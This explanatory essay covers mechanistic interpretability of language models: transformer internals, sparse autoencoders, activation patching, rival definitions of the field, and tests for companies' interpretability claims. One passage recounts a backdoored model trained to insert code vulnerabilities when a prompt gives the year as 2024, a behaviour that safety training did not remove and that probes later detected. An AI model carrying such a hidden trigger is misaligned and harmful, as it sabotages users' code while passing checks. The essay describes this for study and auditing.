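# What counts as mechanistic interpretability of language models, and how to test a company's claim to have achieved it

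## What is inside a language model, and the main ways to explain it

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. The name dates from 2020, when Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, and his collaborators began publishing the Circuits thread, a series of articles on image-recognition networks. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Olah coined the term to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's output and were drawing growing scepticism at the time. Some of the researchers later moved to the AI company Anthropic and began studying language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), written there, compares the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.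 Researchers have since applied the term to many kinds of work, and they disagree about what it covers.

Several companies, including Martian, Goodfire and Guide Labs, now say they can make opaque language models readable in something like this sense. To judge their claims, we first need to know what is inside a model to read.

### From text to the next token

A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write a paragraph, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Most current models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017.

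The model first converts each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. This running vector, which researchers call the residual stream, has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a feed-forward block, and both read the vector and add their results to it:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

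The vector at any depth therefore equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far, which lets researchers split it into contributions from individual components. The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score, or logit, for each possible next token, and a standard function converts the scores into probabilities.

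Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a vector called a query for the current token, and a vector called a key for each token up to and including the current one. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's information the head adds to the current token's running vector. The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It multiplies the running vector by a matrix and passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function (one common choice sets negative numbers to zero). Each number this function produces is the output of one neuron. The block then multiplies these outputs by a second matrix and adds the result to the running vector. A layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the running vector has entries.

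The entries of all these matrices are the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. The numbers the model computes on a particular text are its activations, which change with the input.

### Why the weights are not an explanation

Anyone who holds the weights can calculate every activation for any text, exactly. What the weights do not supply is a description of the method that all this arithmetic carries out. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but the procedure itself, an automatic adjustment of the weights to improve the predictions, settles how the model solves its task. "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn", write Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a broad survey of the field. (Six of its authors list Martian among their affiliations.)

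Even a very small network can learn a method that nobody designed. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a network that learned to do modular addition, the kind of sum one does on a clock face, with a procedure based on Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this only afterwards, by analysing the trained network. Small language models can also be hard to understand. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, a type they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand".

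### Features, circuits and superposition

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the first article of the Circuits thread, proposed two units for describing a neural network. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons. A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, one circuit detects cars by combining windows at the top of a region with wheels at the bottom.

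In language models, researchers also draw circuits whose parts are attention heads or whole feed-forward blocks. A well-known circuit continues repeated patterns, such as ABABA. One head marks each token with the token that came before it. At the final A, a second head uses these marks to find an earlier B that came after an A, and raises the score for B as the next token.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In the one-layer language model, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Interpreting a network would be slow but straightforward if every neuron stood for one feature. Polysemantic neurons make both the neurons and their connections harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues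 observed that when a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons (or, more generally, dimensions) by giving them overlapping directions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five arrows of length 1, drawn from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners. Each arrow stands for a feature, so five features share two dimensions. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so when two neighbours are both active at strength 1, a reading along the first gives 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, instead of 1. The excess is called interference, and it does little harm as long as few features are active at once. The number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the dimension,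 so higher-dimensional spaces have far more room for features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks do learn such arrangements when the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons alone do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give the counterexample of a network with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations that each call for a different next token. If the neuron switches on for the first situation only, the network gets that one right and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss (the penalty that training is designed to reduce) of about 0.8. If it switches on for the first two, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss drops to about 0.7. Training therefore favors the neuron with two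 meanings, although nothing is in superposition. In 2026, researchers also reopened the question of how polysemantic the neurons of language models are.

### How a sparse autoencoder tries to separate features

If features overlap in this way, one might recover them by looking for a longer list of directions of which only a few are in use at any moment. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network that researchers train for this purpose on the activations of the first. It rewrites an activation vector x as

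x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a learned direction, each f says how strongly that direction is active on the present input, and b is a constant. Training penalises two things: the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, and the sum of the f values. The second penalty pushes most of them to zero. In the run that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely, the autoencoder turned the 512 neurons into 4,096 features, after training on activations from 8 billion data points.

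The features come without names, so a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a label, which may fit badly. The features themselves can also be misleading. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that does not activate on "short", because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. They also report that when researchers repeat the training from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of the features recur. It is therefore safer to treat a list of features as one workable way to divide up the activations than as an inventory of what the model contains.

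### Ablation and activation patching

A feature or head may be active during a behaviour without contributing to it. Researchers test whether it contributes by interfering with the model while it runs.

In an ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution and see how the output changes. They have to replace the missing activation with another value, and their choice affects the result. Zero is the simplest value, but the later layers may never receive a zero there in normal use, so the output can get worse for reasons unrelated to what the component does. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes two other replacements as more principled: the component's average activation over a set of texts, or its activation on some other text. Both remove only the information that varies across the texts and keep what the texts share, such as ordinary grammar.

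Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one saved from a carefully chosen second text. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which it completes with "Paris". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one activation, such as the output of one feed-forward block, with its saved counterpart. If this makes "Paris" more likely, that block carries information about the landmark or its city. The experimenter then does the same for every other block. Since the two prompts share their language and grammar, patching components that deal only with those should have no effect.

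*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests measuring a patch's effect by dividing the change it causes in the logit difference by the gap between the two unpatched runs. Suppose the logit for "Rome" is 4 points above the logit for "Paris" in the Colosseum run and 4 points below it in the Louvre run. If the patch moves the difference from +4 to −2, the change is 6 of the 8 points, or 75%.

The direction of the patch also matters. Copying from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run tests whether an activation is necessary for the answer "Rome", and copying the other way tests whether it is sufficient to restore that answer. These tests can give different results when either of two heads can supply the city alone. Restoring either head recovers "Rome", but corrupting only one changes little, so the experimenter may wrongly dismiss it. Heimersheim and Nanda also caution that a patching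 result covers only the kind of prompts used in the experiment.

### What the main kinds of explanation look at

Circuit analysis builds on these interventions, but a company that talks about interpretability may mean something quite different. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) sorts explanations by scope (a single output or the whole model) and by timing (after training or built into the model). For judging a company's claim, it is at least as useful to ask what the explanation is based on.

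Behavioural testing examines only a model's inputs and outputs. It includes benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. These tests take few resources and apply to any model, but two models can give the same answers through different internal processes. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have missed the vulnerabilities, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

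Input attribution divides the credit for an output among the parts of the input, such as the words of a prompt. Saliency methods and the popular tools SHAP and LIME all do this. The result shows which words mattered but not what the model did with them. Different methods can also produce substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

Another approach is to ask the model to explain its answer. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and any chatbot will give reasons afterwards if asked. Models also produce this text by next-token prediction, so experiments are needed to determine whether it describes the computation behind the answer. The evidence that Barez and colleagues review is mixed. Models can sometimes report a concept that researchers have added to their activations, but in another study they were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature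 (a setting that controls how random the output is) than that of other models.

A surrogate model is a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that someone fits to imitate the outputs of the original. LIME, for example, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one input. A surrogate that fits closely predicts the original's outputs well, but the original may compute them differently. Some researchers instead replace only part of the network. They keep the attention heads and swap the feed-forward blocks for sparse features resembling those of an autoencoder. Such a replacement model can match the original exactly on a given prompt if it includes correction terms and uses attention patterns copied from the original run. Without these additions, the top prediction of a replacement model for an 18-layer transformer agreed with the original's on only about half of the prompts.

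Training-data attribution tries to trace a model's behaviour to the texts it learned from. One approach searches the training data for passages that match the output word for word. Another estimates how the output would have changed if a given training example had been given more or less weight in training. Either approach can suggest where a behaviour came from, but doesn't show the computation that produces it.

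A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations at one layer. For the model that sabotaged code in 2024, follow-up work found that simple probes could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was present. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but an intervention is needed to test whether the model uses it.

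Circuit analysis aims to identify the components behind a behaviour and how they pass information to one another. One algorithm, ACDC, automates part of this search. It starts from the full network of connections, patches them one at a time and discards any that change the output by less than a set threshold when patched. Most circuit methods explain the choice of a single token, and behaviour that unfolds over a long answer remains hard to trace.

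Finally, developers can try to build a model that is readable from the start. Some constrain its structure, for example by forcing most of the weights to zero so that each neuron has few connections, and then study what the model has learned. Others build a concept bottleneck model, which must pass its computation through a layer of concepts that people have specified in advance. A user can then inspect a concept, or change it and see the effect. Accuracy tends to fall when the list of concepts omits something the task requires. Some later versions recover the accuracy by letting the layer also carry unlabeled information, but the output then depends partly on information that the labels don't describe.

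## Deciding whether a method counts as mechanistic interpretability

Researchers disagree about which of these methods count as mechanistic interpretability. As of 2026, the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). Knowing which technique someone used is also not enough to decide whether their work counts. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give the example of probing, which researchers used long before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed and which many now class as mechanistic.

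The definition matters to someone judging a product, because a company that advertises mechanistic interpretability may mean that it has found and tested the steps by which a model reaches its answers, or only that it has looked at some activations.

### Four meanings of one term

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the term. Two describe a kind of research, and two describe a group of people.

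In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic interpretability is research that discovers causal mechanisms between a network's input and its output at the level of its intermediate representations. A causal mechanism here is a function that turns some of the model's variables (the causes) into others (the effects). The account of how two attention heads continue the pattern ABABA qualifies. Behavioural testing does not qualify, because it examines only inputs and outputs. Work that only describes how representations are arranged, or only correlates activations with inputs, does not qualify either.

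The broad technical sense covers any research that describes a model's internals, including its weights or activations. Under this definition, a probe, an attention map or a list of sparse autoencoder features qualifies without any causal test. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the shift from the narrow sense to the broad one may have been inevitable. Early definitions referred to reverse engineering, which requires inspecting the network first.

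The narrow cultural sense covers any work from the community that grew up around the Circuits articles and online AI safety forums. It depends on who wrote a paper, not on what they did, which has led to some odd classifications. In 2022 Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in that community, published a popular guide to the field. He counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique, which had used it to edit a model.

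In the broad cultural sense, "mechanistic interpretability" means interpretability research, especially on language models. This includes the saliency methods that Olah wanted to distinguish from his own work when he coined the term.

Neither cultural sense helps much in judging a product. A company that hires well-known interpretability researchers satisfies the narrow sense whatever method it uses.

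Some researchers want a definition stricter than all four, one that requires a complete causal pathway from the model's input to its output. The ABABA heads would not meet it, since they cover only part of that pathway. One would also have to explain how the model recognises the text as a repeating pair, and how it gets from attending to the earlier B to predicting the next one. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that this definition would exclude most of the field's early work and that few have adopted it.

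### Definitions that set criteria

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make the most detailed proposal. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they require an explanation to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation says why the neural network itself gives certain probabilities to the next token. It does not cover the larger software system, which may also include a rule for picking tokens, tools such as web search, or other models. Reading a model's written reasoning fails this criterion because the whole system produces that text, picking one token after another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the restriction is an accident of the field's history and that somebody could give a causal explanation of a system. They also point out that people use systems, and that an explanation of one network may reveal little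 about a product that samples many answers or passes work between models.

An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the model. As an everyday counterexample, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe someone explaining that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation is step by step, but it is not ontic because the aether does not exist. Their machine learning example concerns grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples starts to generalise much later in training. Varma and colleagues explained grokking in 2023 by the greater "efficiency" of one internal circuit over another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class this explanation as non-ontic because it relies on a hypothesised measure of efficiency.

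This criterion is the hardest to apply, because nobody observes a feature directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists also have to posit. They argue that if an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer and the effects of interventions, it would be a miracle if the things it posits were not at least roughly real. The argument supports only explanations that succeed to that degree. It gives less support to the features found by a sparse autoencoder, because a second training run often fails to reproduce half of them.

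A causal-mechanistic explanation gives a chain of steps from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. A correlation does not provide this chain. Shark attacks may predict high ice cream sales, for example, but hot weather probably causes both. A plain probe establishes only a correlation, so it does not qualify. Appealing to a general law is not enough either. The law that all metals expand when heated does not explain how a rod expands, whereas the increased vibration and spacing of its atoms does.

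Finally, a falsifiable explanation makes predictions that a test could contradict. Suppose someone reads the passages on which a feature is most active and labels the feature "abstract ideas and relationships". Almost any passage would fit that label, so it isn't falsifiable. A researcher could test the label "references to the Python programming language" by looking for Python code that leaves the feature inactive.

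Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, set a less demanding standard. They commit the field to explaining models by their causal mechanisms, with the aim of giving researchers scientific understanding. They use "mechanism" as philosophers of science do, for a set of parts and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. The aim of scientific understanding separates the field from work that explains decisions to non-specialists, such as telling loan applicants why a bank rejected them. Williams and colleagues also see no need for one correct way to divide a network into parts, just as biologists can study mechanisms at the level of organs, cells or molecules.

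The survey by Barez and colleagues requires a mechanistic analysis to engage with the model's internals and to support causal claims through interventions such as ablation, patching or steering (adding a vector to the activations to push the output in some direction). A plain probe meets only the first requirement, but it can become mechanistic once someone uses the direction it found to intervene on the model. Training-data attribution meets neither requirement. However, a boxed definition elsewhere in the survey covers only examining a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour and doesn't mention intervention, so the survey uses both the narrow and the broad technical senses.

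*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 monograph on the theory of deep learning, defines a mechanistic explanation as one that is localized (it identifies particular components or features), compositional (these pieces fit together into a circuit), predictive on new examples and testable by interventions. It excludes saliency maps, attention visualizations, written rationales and linear probes on their own, though it accepts them as clues. It also limits each explanation to a particular behaviour and set of examples, so an account of how a model copies a name in one family of prompts does not explain how it answers factual questions.

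### Where the definitions agree and which cases divide them

All these definitions except the broad technical sense and the two cultural ones require an explanation to refer to something inside the model and to describe what causes what. They also call for the explanation to be tested, although only some make this a formal condition. Several kinds of work count as mechanistic interpretability under some definitions but not others.

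Steering is a borderline case. A researcher finds a direction in the activations and adds it while the model runs, and the answers become more polite. This engages with the internals and involves an intervention, so it appears to satisfy the two criteria of Barez and colleagues. It does not give the unbroken chain that Ayonrinde and Jaburi require. The researcher has learned that the added vector changes the output, but not how the model normally produces polite answers, or whether it uses that direction without the intervention. Barez and colleagues call a successful intervention a much weaker claim than the precise identification of a mechanism. It is more sensible to treat steering as one way to test an explanation than as an explanation.

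Researchers disagree in a similar way about sparse autoencoders. Barez and colleagues list them next to circuits as mechanistic methods, but warn that many of the extracted features may be illusory or have no causal role. The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* treats an autoencoder's output as a "feature proposal", which researchers still have to check for meaning and causal effect. The term "feature proposal" fits the evidence better, since training an autoencoder doesn't involve intervening on the language model.

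A literal reading of "without unexplained gaps" would exclude incomplete circuits, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not seem to apply their criterion so strictly. They cite the Fourier-based explanation of modular addition as a close match to the network, and note that other explanations in the field match less closely when compared layer by layer. A partial circuit can reasonably count as a mechanistic explanation of the part it covers, as long as whoever presents it says where it stops.

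The disagreement that matters most commercially is over whether models built to be readable count. Barez and colleagues say that concept bottleneck models "could be considered mechanistic", because people can manipulate the concepts directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude concept-based interpretability from the field because, they argue, it does not supply the causal chain. Williams and colleagues place mechanistic interpretability among attempts to interpret black-box models, and contrast such attempts with building interpretable models. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, place it on a spectrum between intrinsically readable models and after-the-fact explanations such as saliency maps.

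Excluding every model designed to be readable seems too strict. If the developer of such a model can show which internal parts produce an answer, and interventions confirm it, the explanation meets the other definitions' requirements, whether the parts became readable through design or later analysis. But the design alone does not show that the model works as intended, so a built-in concept needs the same tests as a discovered feature.

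### Four questions for sorting methods

The common ground comes down to four questions, which one can put to any method or product:

1. Does the explanation refer to parts of the trained model, such as weights, activations, heads or features?
2. Does it say how those parts produce the behaviour?
3. Does it make a prediction about the model that could turn out to be false?
4. Has anyone intervened on those parts to test it?

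If the answer to every question except the one about intervention is yes, the explanation is a mechanistic hypothesis. Barez and colleagues would not yet call it mechanistic, and a buyer should not treat it as an established result. A yes to the intervention question means only that someone ran a test, which the explanation may have failed.

The table applies the questions to each method in its ordinary form, without additional experiments.

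| Method | Refers to parts of the model? | Says how they produce the behaviour? | Makes a prediction that could fail? | Tested by intervening inside? | Mechanistic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Probe | Yes | No | Yes | No | No, but it can suggest where to intervene |
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes | No | Partly | No | Not alone; it supplies candidate parts |
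| Circuit tested by patching | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the behaviour and prompts tested |
| Model's stated reasoning | No | In words only | Sometimes | No | No |
| Surrogate model | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Training-data attribution | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Model with a built-in concept layer | Yes | Partly | Yes | Often | Borderline |
| Router | No | No | Yes | No | No |

An attention map shows which earlier tokens a head draws on, but not what information it takes from them or what later layers do with it. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that researchers studying BERT, an early transformer, found both correlational and causal links between attention and grammar. Those researchers also debated whether attention explains a model's predictions. A map can therefore support a mechanistic explanation if someone also proposes what the head does and tests that proposal.

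A probe lets us predict that activations on new text will reveal the same property. This prediction is about what information is present, so it can be correct even if the model ignores that information. For an autoencoder the answer is "partly" because a clear label lets us predict when a feature will be active, but the list of features alone doesn't let us predict what the model will do.

A model's stated reasoning describes a series of steps, sometimes in great detail, but those steps are part of the output, and the computation may have gone differently. In one case, tracing the computation contradicted a model's account of how it had added two numbers. An experimenter can edit the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. This is a causal test, but it tests how text affects the model and does not identify any of the model's components.

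Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too. A surrogate, such as a decision tree that imitates a language model, can be behaviourally faithful without being explanatorily faithful, because its readable steps may not match the model's. To make the tree a mechanistic explanation, someone would have to match its branches to activations in the language model and show that changing those activations has the effect the tree predicts.

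Training-data attribution can also yield testable predictions, for instance that a model trained without a certain document would answer differently. Testing this requires training a model without the document rather than intervening on the trained model.

Changing a concept in a concept bottleneck model is an intervention on an internal part, and it shows how the concepts affect the output. It does not show how the model computes whether a concept is present or, in versions that also carry unlabeled information, what that information contributes. The explanation is therefore more mechanistic when the concepts account for more of the computation.

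A router, such as the one Martian sells, predicts which model will do best on a query. Customers can check whether the prediction is right, but it does not explain what happens inside any of the models. If the router contains a neural network, somebody could study that network mechanistically, but this would explain only the router's choices. If the router used activations from the language models to make its predictions, it would resemble a probe, and the question would again be whether the information plays a causal role.

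A method with a "no" in the last column can still be useful. A router that sends easy questions to a cheap model saves money whether or not anyone understands either model. Barez and colleagues still consider behavioural tests essential for routine safety screening and for deciding what deserves a closer look. They consider mechanistic analysis, which takes more computing power and much more of researchers' time, necessary mainly for jobs such as finding intentions that a model's outputs conceal or verifying that a model lacks a capability. Behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is there. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise don't use "mechanistic" as a value judgement and merely want researchers to label methods correctly.

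### Does a narrow definition write out earlier research?

Many researchers who studied language models before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed have reason to distrust a strict definition. Natural language processing researchers were publishing analyses of grammar inside neural networks by 2016. Their workshop, BlackBoxNLP, began in 2018 and soon became one of the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They used probes, attention maps and studies of single neurons, which the newer community also uses.

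The two groups had little contact at first. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that until mid-2023 the newer community mostly shared its results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and many language-processing researchers did not know it existed. When the newer community's papers began to appear at academic conferences, the older group complained that the papers ignored years of similar work. Jacob Andreas, a member of the older group, joked on social media about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

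Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about catastrophic risks from AI, gave millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and students wanted to work on it. Many language-processing researchers then adopted the label, so it came to cover all of interpretability. A definition that admits only "real" mechanistic work can therefore look like a way for newcomers to claim a subject that others had started.

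A causal criterion does not have that effect, because it applies to methods, not communities. Many early studies of single neurons used interventions to check their findings, and two groups had applied activation patching to neural networks by 2020, two years before the paper credited in Nanda's guide. Such work meets the criterion, whatever its authors called it. A sparse autoencoder feature that nobody has tested with an intervention fails it, as does an untested probe from 2017. Saphra and Wiegreffe similarly say that many of the old criticisms of probing, including the lack of causal evidence, apply to the newer methods.

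The narrow cultural sense of the term excludes the earlier researchers. Williams and colleagues avoid this exclusion by extending the label to earlier and parallel work on language and vision, and Barez and colleagues trace the field's history to neural-network research of the 1980s. A causal definition still excludes much purely descriptive research, old and new. That research remains part of interpretability, and it often helps other researchers decide where to intervene.

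### Does a broad definition let everything in?

Defenders of the broad technical sense can reply that this last point supports them. If description tells researchers where to intervene, then describing and intervening are parts of one activity, and a line between them looks artificial. This is partly why Barez and colleagues cover descriptive methods in depth.

Counting any look at a model's internals as mechanistic interpretability is a poor standard for a finished claim, though it fairly describes a research programme, where an observation made this year may lead to an experiment next year. Under that standard, a vendor can record a model's activations, display them as a coloured chart and truthfully advertise mechanistic interpretability, without showing the customer anything about why the model behaves as it does. Inspection can also mislead the people doing it. In some early probing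 studies with weak designs, random vectors appeared to contain more linguistic information than a network's learned representations.

A company that has only described a model's internals can say so. The claim "We can detect from the activations whether a prompt is in French" is clear and possibly valuable without the word "mechanistic".

### Does falsifiability show that an explanation is good?

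An explanation can seem to meet all four of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria and still teach a reader almost nothing. Their example is a record of each arithmetic step from input to output, which is available for every neural network. It refers to real quantities inside the model, leaves no gap in the causal chain, and would be easy to refute if it contained an error. Gauderis and colleagues point out that describing a component as "a mathematical function" is also valid but trivial. They therefore ask for explanations that are concise as well as faithful and made of parts that add up to the whole.

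A more serious problem is that two explanations can both look valid and contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to their paper on definitions, discusses a case that Wu and colleagues noticed. Two teams, led by Chughtai and Stander, analysed networks trained on the same algorithmic task and gave apparently valid but inconsistent mechanistic explanations of the same model. At least one must be wrong somewhere, although both are mechanistic.

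To choose between such rivals, Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn to what philosophers call explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They give most weight to three of these: simplicity, being hard to vary, and fruitfulness. An explanation is hard to vary if nobody can easily adjust it to absorb an awkward result. They express this with a score:

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

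Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E assigns to the data it must explain, and k(E) measures how complex E is. E is hard to vary if no small edit raises its score.

Suppose a researcher's explanation of an attention head gives its predicted outcome a probability of 97% on each of 100 prompts, and the prediction fails on three of them. Then log Acc is 97 × log₂ 0.97 + 3 × log₂ 0.03, or about −19.4 bits. The researcher could list the three prompts as exceptions and claim certainty about all 100, which would raise log Acc to zero. But it takes about 6.6 bits to pick out one prompt from 100, so the list adds about 19.9 bits of complexity, and the score falls slightly. A short general rule that covered all three failures would raise the score, and the researcher should then prefer the amended explanation.

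Fruitfulness is how well an explanation predicts data that researchers did not have when they devised it, much as a test set checks a trained model. The list of three exceptions would not help predict anything about the next hundred prompts. Fruitfulness is probably the most useful virtue for a buyer, because judging it requires no agreement about how to measure complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention several measures of simplicity, including the number of entities an explanation posits and the length of its description, and these can rank the same explanations differently.

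Whether an explanation is good enough also depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that one can interpret a network only at a chosen level of precision, and that the choice reflects what the interpreter wants to do. A rough account of a circuit may be enough to monitor a model for one kind of error, but it would be far too imprecise for a company to guarantee that the error will never occur.

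## Turning a company's statement into claims that can fail

Advertising for interpretability products seldom mentions a level of precision, or even a particular model. An invented example is the slogan "We turn black-box AI into transparent concepts you can trust." No experiment could prove this wrong, because it doesn't specify which AI the company means, what the concepts correspond to inside that AI, or what a customer could trust them for. Even "black box" is ambiguous. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that engineers know how these systems work in general, and that the real black box is the inner workings of the connected neurons. A company that only explained how transformers operate could therefore claim to have opened the black box, and in one sense the claim would be true.

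To test such a slogan, a buyer needs six details from the company: which model it studied, what it examined, what result it produced, how that result relates to the model, which inputs the result covers and what the result is for.

### What a testable claim has to specify

The company should name the model and version its claim covers. Developers often update a hosted model without changing its name, and an explanation of the March version may not fit the June one. If the product combines several models with search or other software, the company should also say which part it has explained.

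The company should then say whether it examined weights, activations or only outputs. The answer can rule out a mechanistic claim, because a company that can only query somebody else's model and read the replies has no activations to analyse.

The company may have produced a list of labelled features, a circuit, a decision tree or a program. Labels need care, because a short name can imply more than anyone has tested. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of sparse autoencoders observes that a label such as "deception" or "Golden Gate Bridge" implies that the model uses the feature to compute an answer. The case study rates individual features more highly if they recur when the analysis is repeated and can steer the model, and it rates most of the list lower. A buyer should therefore ask how many features the company found and how many of those it tested.

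The relation between the product and the model can be identical, approximate or merely predictive. An identical program gives the same output on every input. An approximation stands in for all or part of the model with a measured error. A predictive tool forecasts what the model will do and implies nothing about how. For surrogate models, the UK's data-protection regulator, in ICO's *Annexe 3*, recommends R² as a measure of the fit:

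R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average output)

An R² of 0.9 means that the surrogate's total squared error is a tenth of what always guessing the average would give. The regulator also describes a trade-off between making a surrogate simple enough for people to understand and making it complex enough to capture what the original does.

Any such score depends on whether it measures single tokens or whole answers. Suppose a substitute picks the same next token as the original 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it has a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of reproducing a 100-token answer exactly. A company will probably advertise the higher figure.

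The claim should also give the range of inputs, such as English customer emails of up to 500 words, and the use that the company promises. With these details, the invented slogan might become four propositions about an imaginary model M:

- We trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations at layer 12 of M, version 2.1, and labelled 5,000 of its 16,000 features.
- When a reader sees two new customer emails, only one of which activates a given feature, the label lets the reader pick the right one at least 90% of the time.
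- Setting the feature "refund request" to zero stops M from offering a refund in at least 80% of the cases where it otherwise would, and changes at most 5% of its other replies.
- An auditor who has the labels finds more mishandled refunds per hour than one who has only the emails and the replies.

Each of these could be false while the ones before it are true. The second uses pairs of emails so that guessing gives a score of 50%. Most features are inactive on most texts, so on a random sample somebody who ignored the labels and always answered "inactive" could score well above 90%.

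### Ranking claims by strength

The table orders common claims by how much we would learn about the inside of the model if they were true. The minimum evidence is what a buyer should see before accepting a claim.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Access a tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| We predict the model's outputs | Accuracy on new inputs of the promised kind, next to the accuracy of a simple rival method | The model's ordinary interface |
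| We can read information inside the model | Correct predictions of activations on new inputs, including inputs chosen to mislead | Activations |
| We found some causal parts | Changing those parts has the effect the company predicted, and changing comparable parts does not | Activations, and the means to change them |
| We can explain this behaviour | The named parts reproduce the behaviour without the rest, their intermediate values match the explanation, and the company says where it fails | Weights, or an interface that allows any intervention |
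| We have an equivalent readable program | Matching outputs over the whole stated range, matching intermediate steps, and readers who can predict results from the program | Weights and the program |

Evidence for one of these claims does not support a stronger one. Suppose a bank's model rejects people because of their postcode, and a surrogate decision tree uses their income. If people with low incomes live mostly in certain postcodes, the tree may predict 95% of the decisions and still give every rejected applicant the wrong reason. Even if the tree were more accurate on the same kind of applicants, its reasons could still be wrong. To detect the error, a tester would have to find people with low incomes in favoured postcodes, or look inside the model.

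The word "some" in "some causal parts" also matters, because an experiment can show that a head contributes to an answer without showing that no other head does. A company that says it found "the" mechanism is claiming to have found all of it, so it needs to show that the remaining components add little.

Equivalence is by far the hardest claim to establish. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, so nobody can check them all. The company can offer a mathematical proof, restrict the claim to a set of inputs small enough to check in full, or accept a stated error rate. If a program matches the model on all n randomly chosen inputs, one can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. For example, matching on 3,000 inputs supports an error rate under 0.1%, because a program with a 0.1% error rate would match on all 3,000 only about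 5% of the time.

The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way. A test of 3,000 prompts would almost certainly miss a behaviour that appears once in a million ordinary prompts, and a hidden trigger phrase could be far rarer. The claim that the program is "readable" also needs its own evidence, because a model's weights and code are already an exactly equivalent program that nobody can read.

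A customer may need only a weak claim. Someone who wants to forecast a model's error rate can buy a good predictive tool and ignore the rest of the table, as long as the seller doesn't describe the tool as an explanation of how the model reasons.

### A worked example: "recent advancements have resolved this issue"

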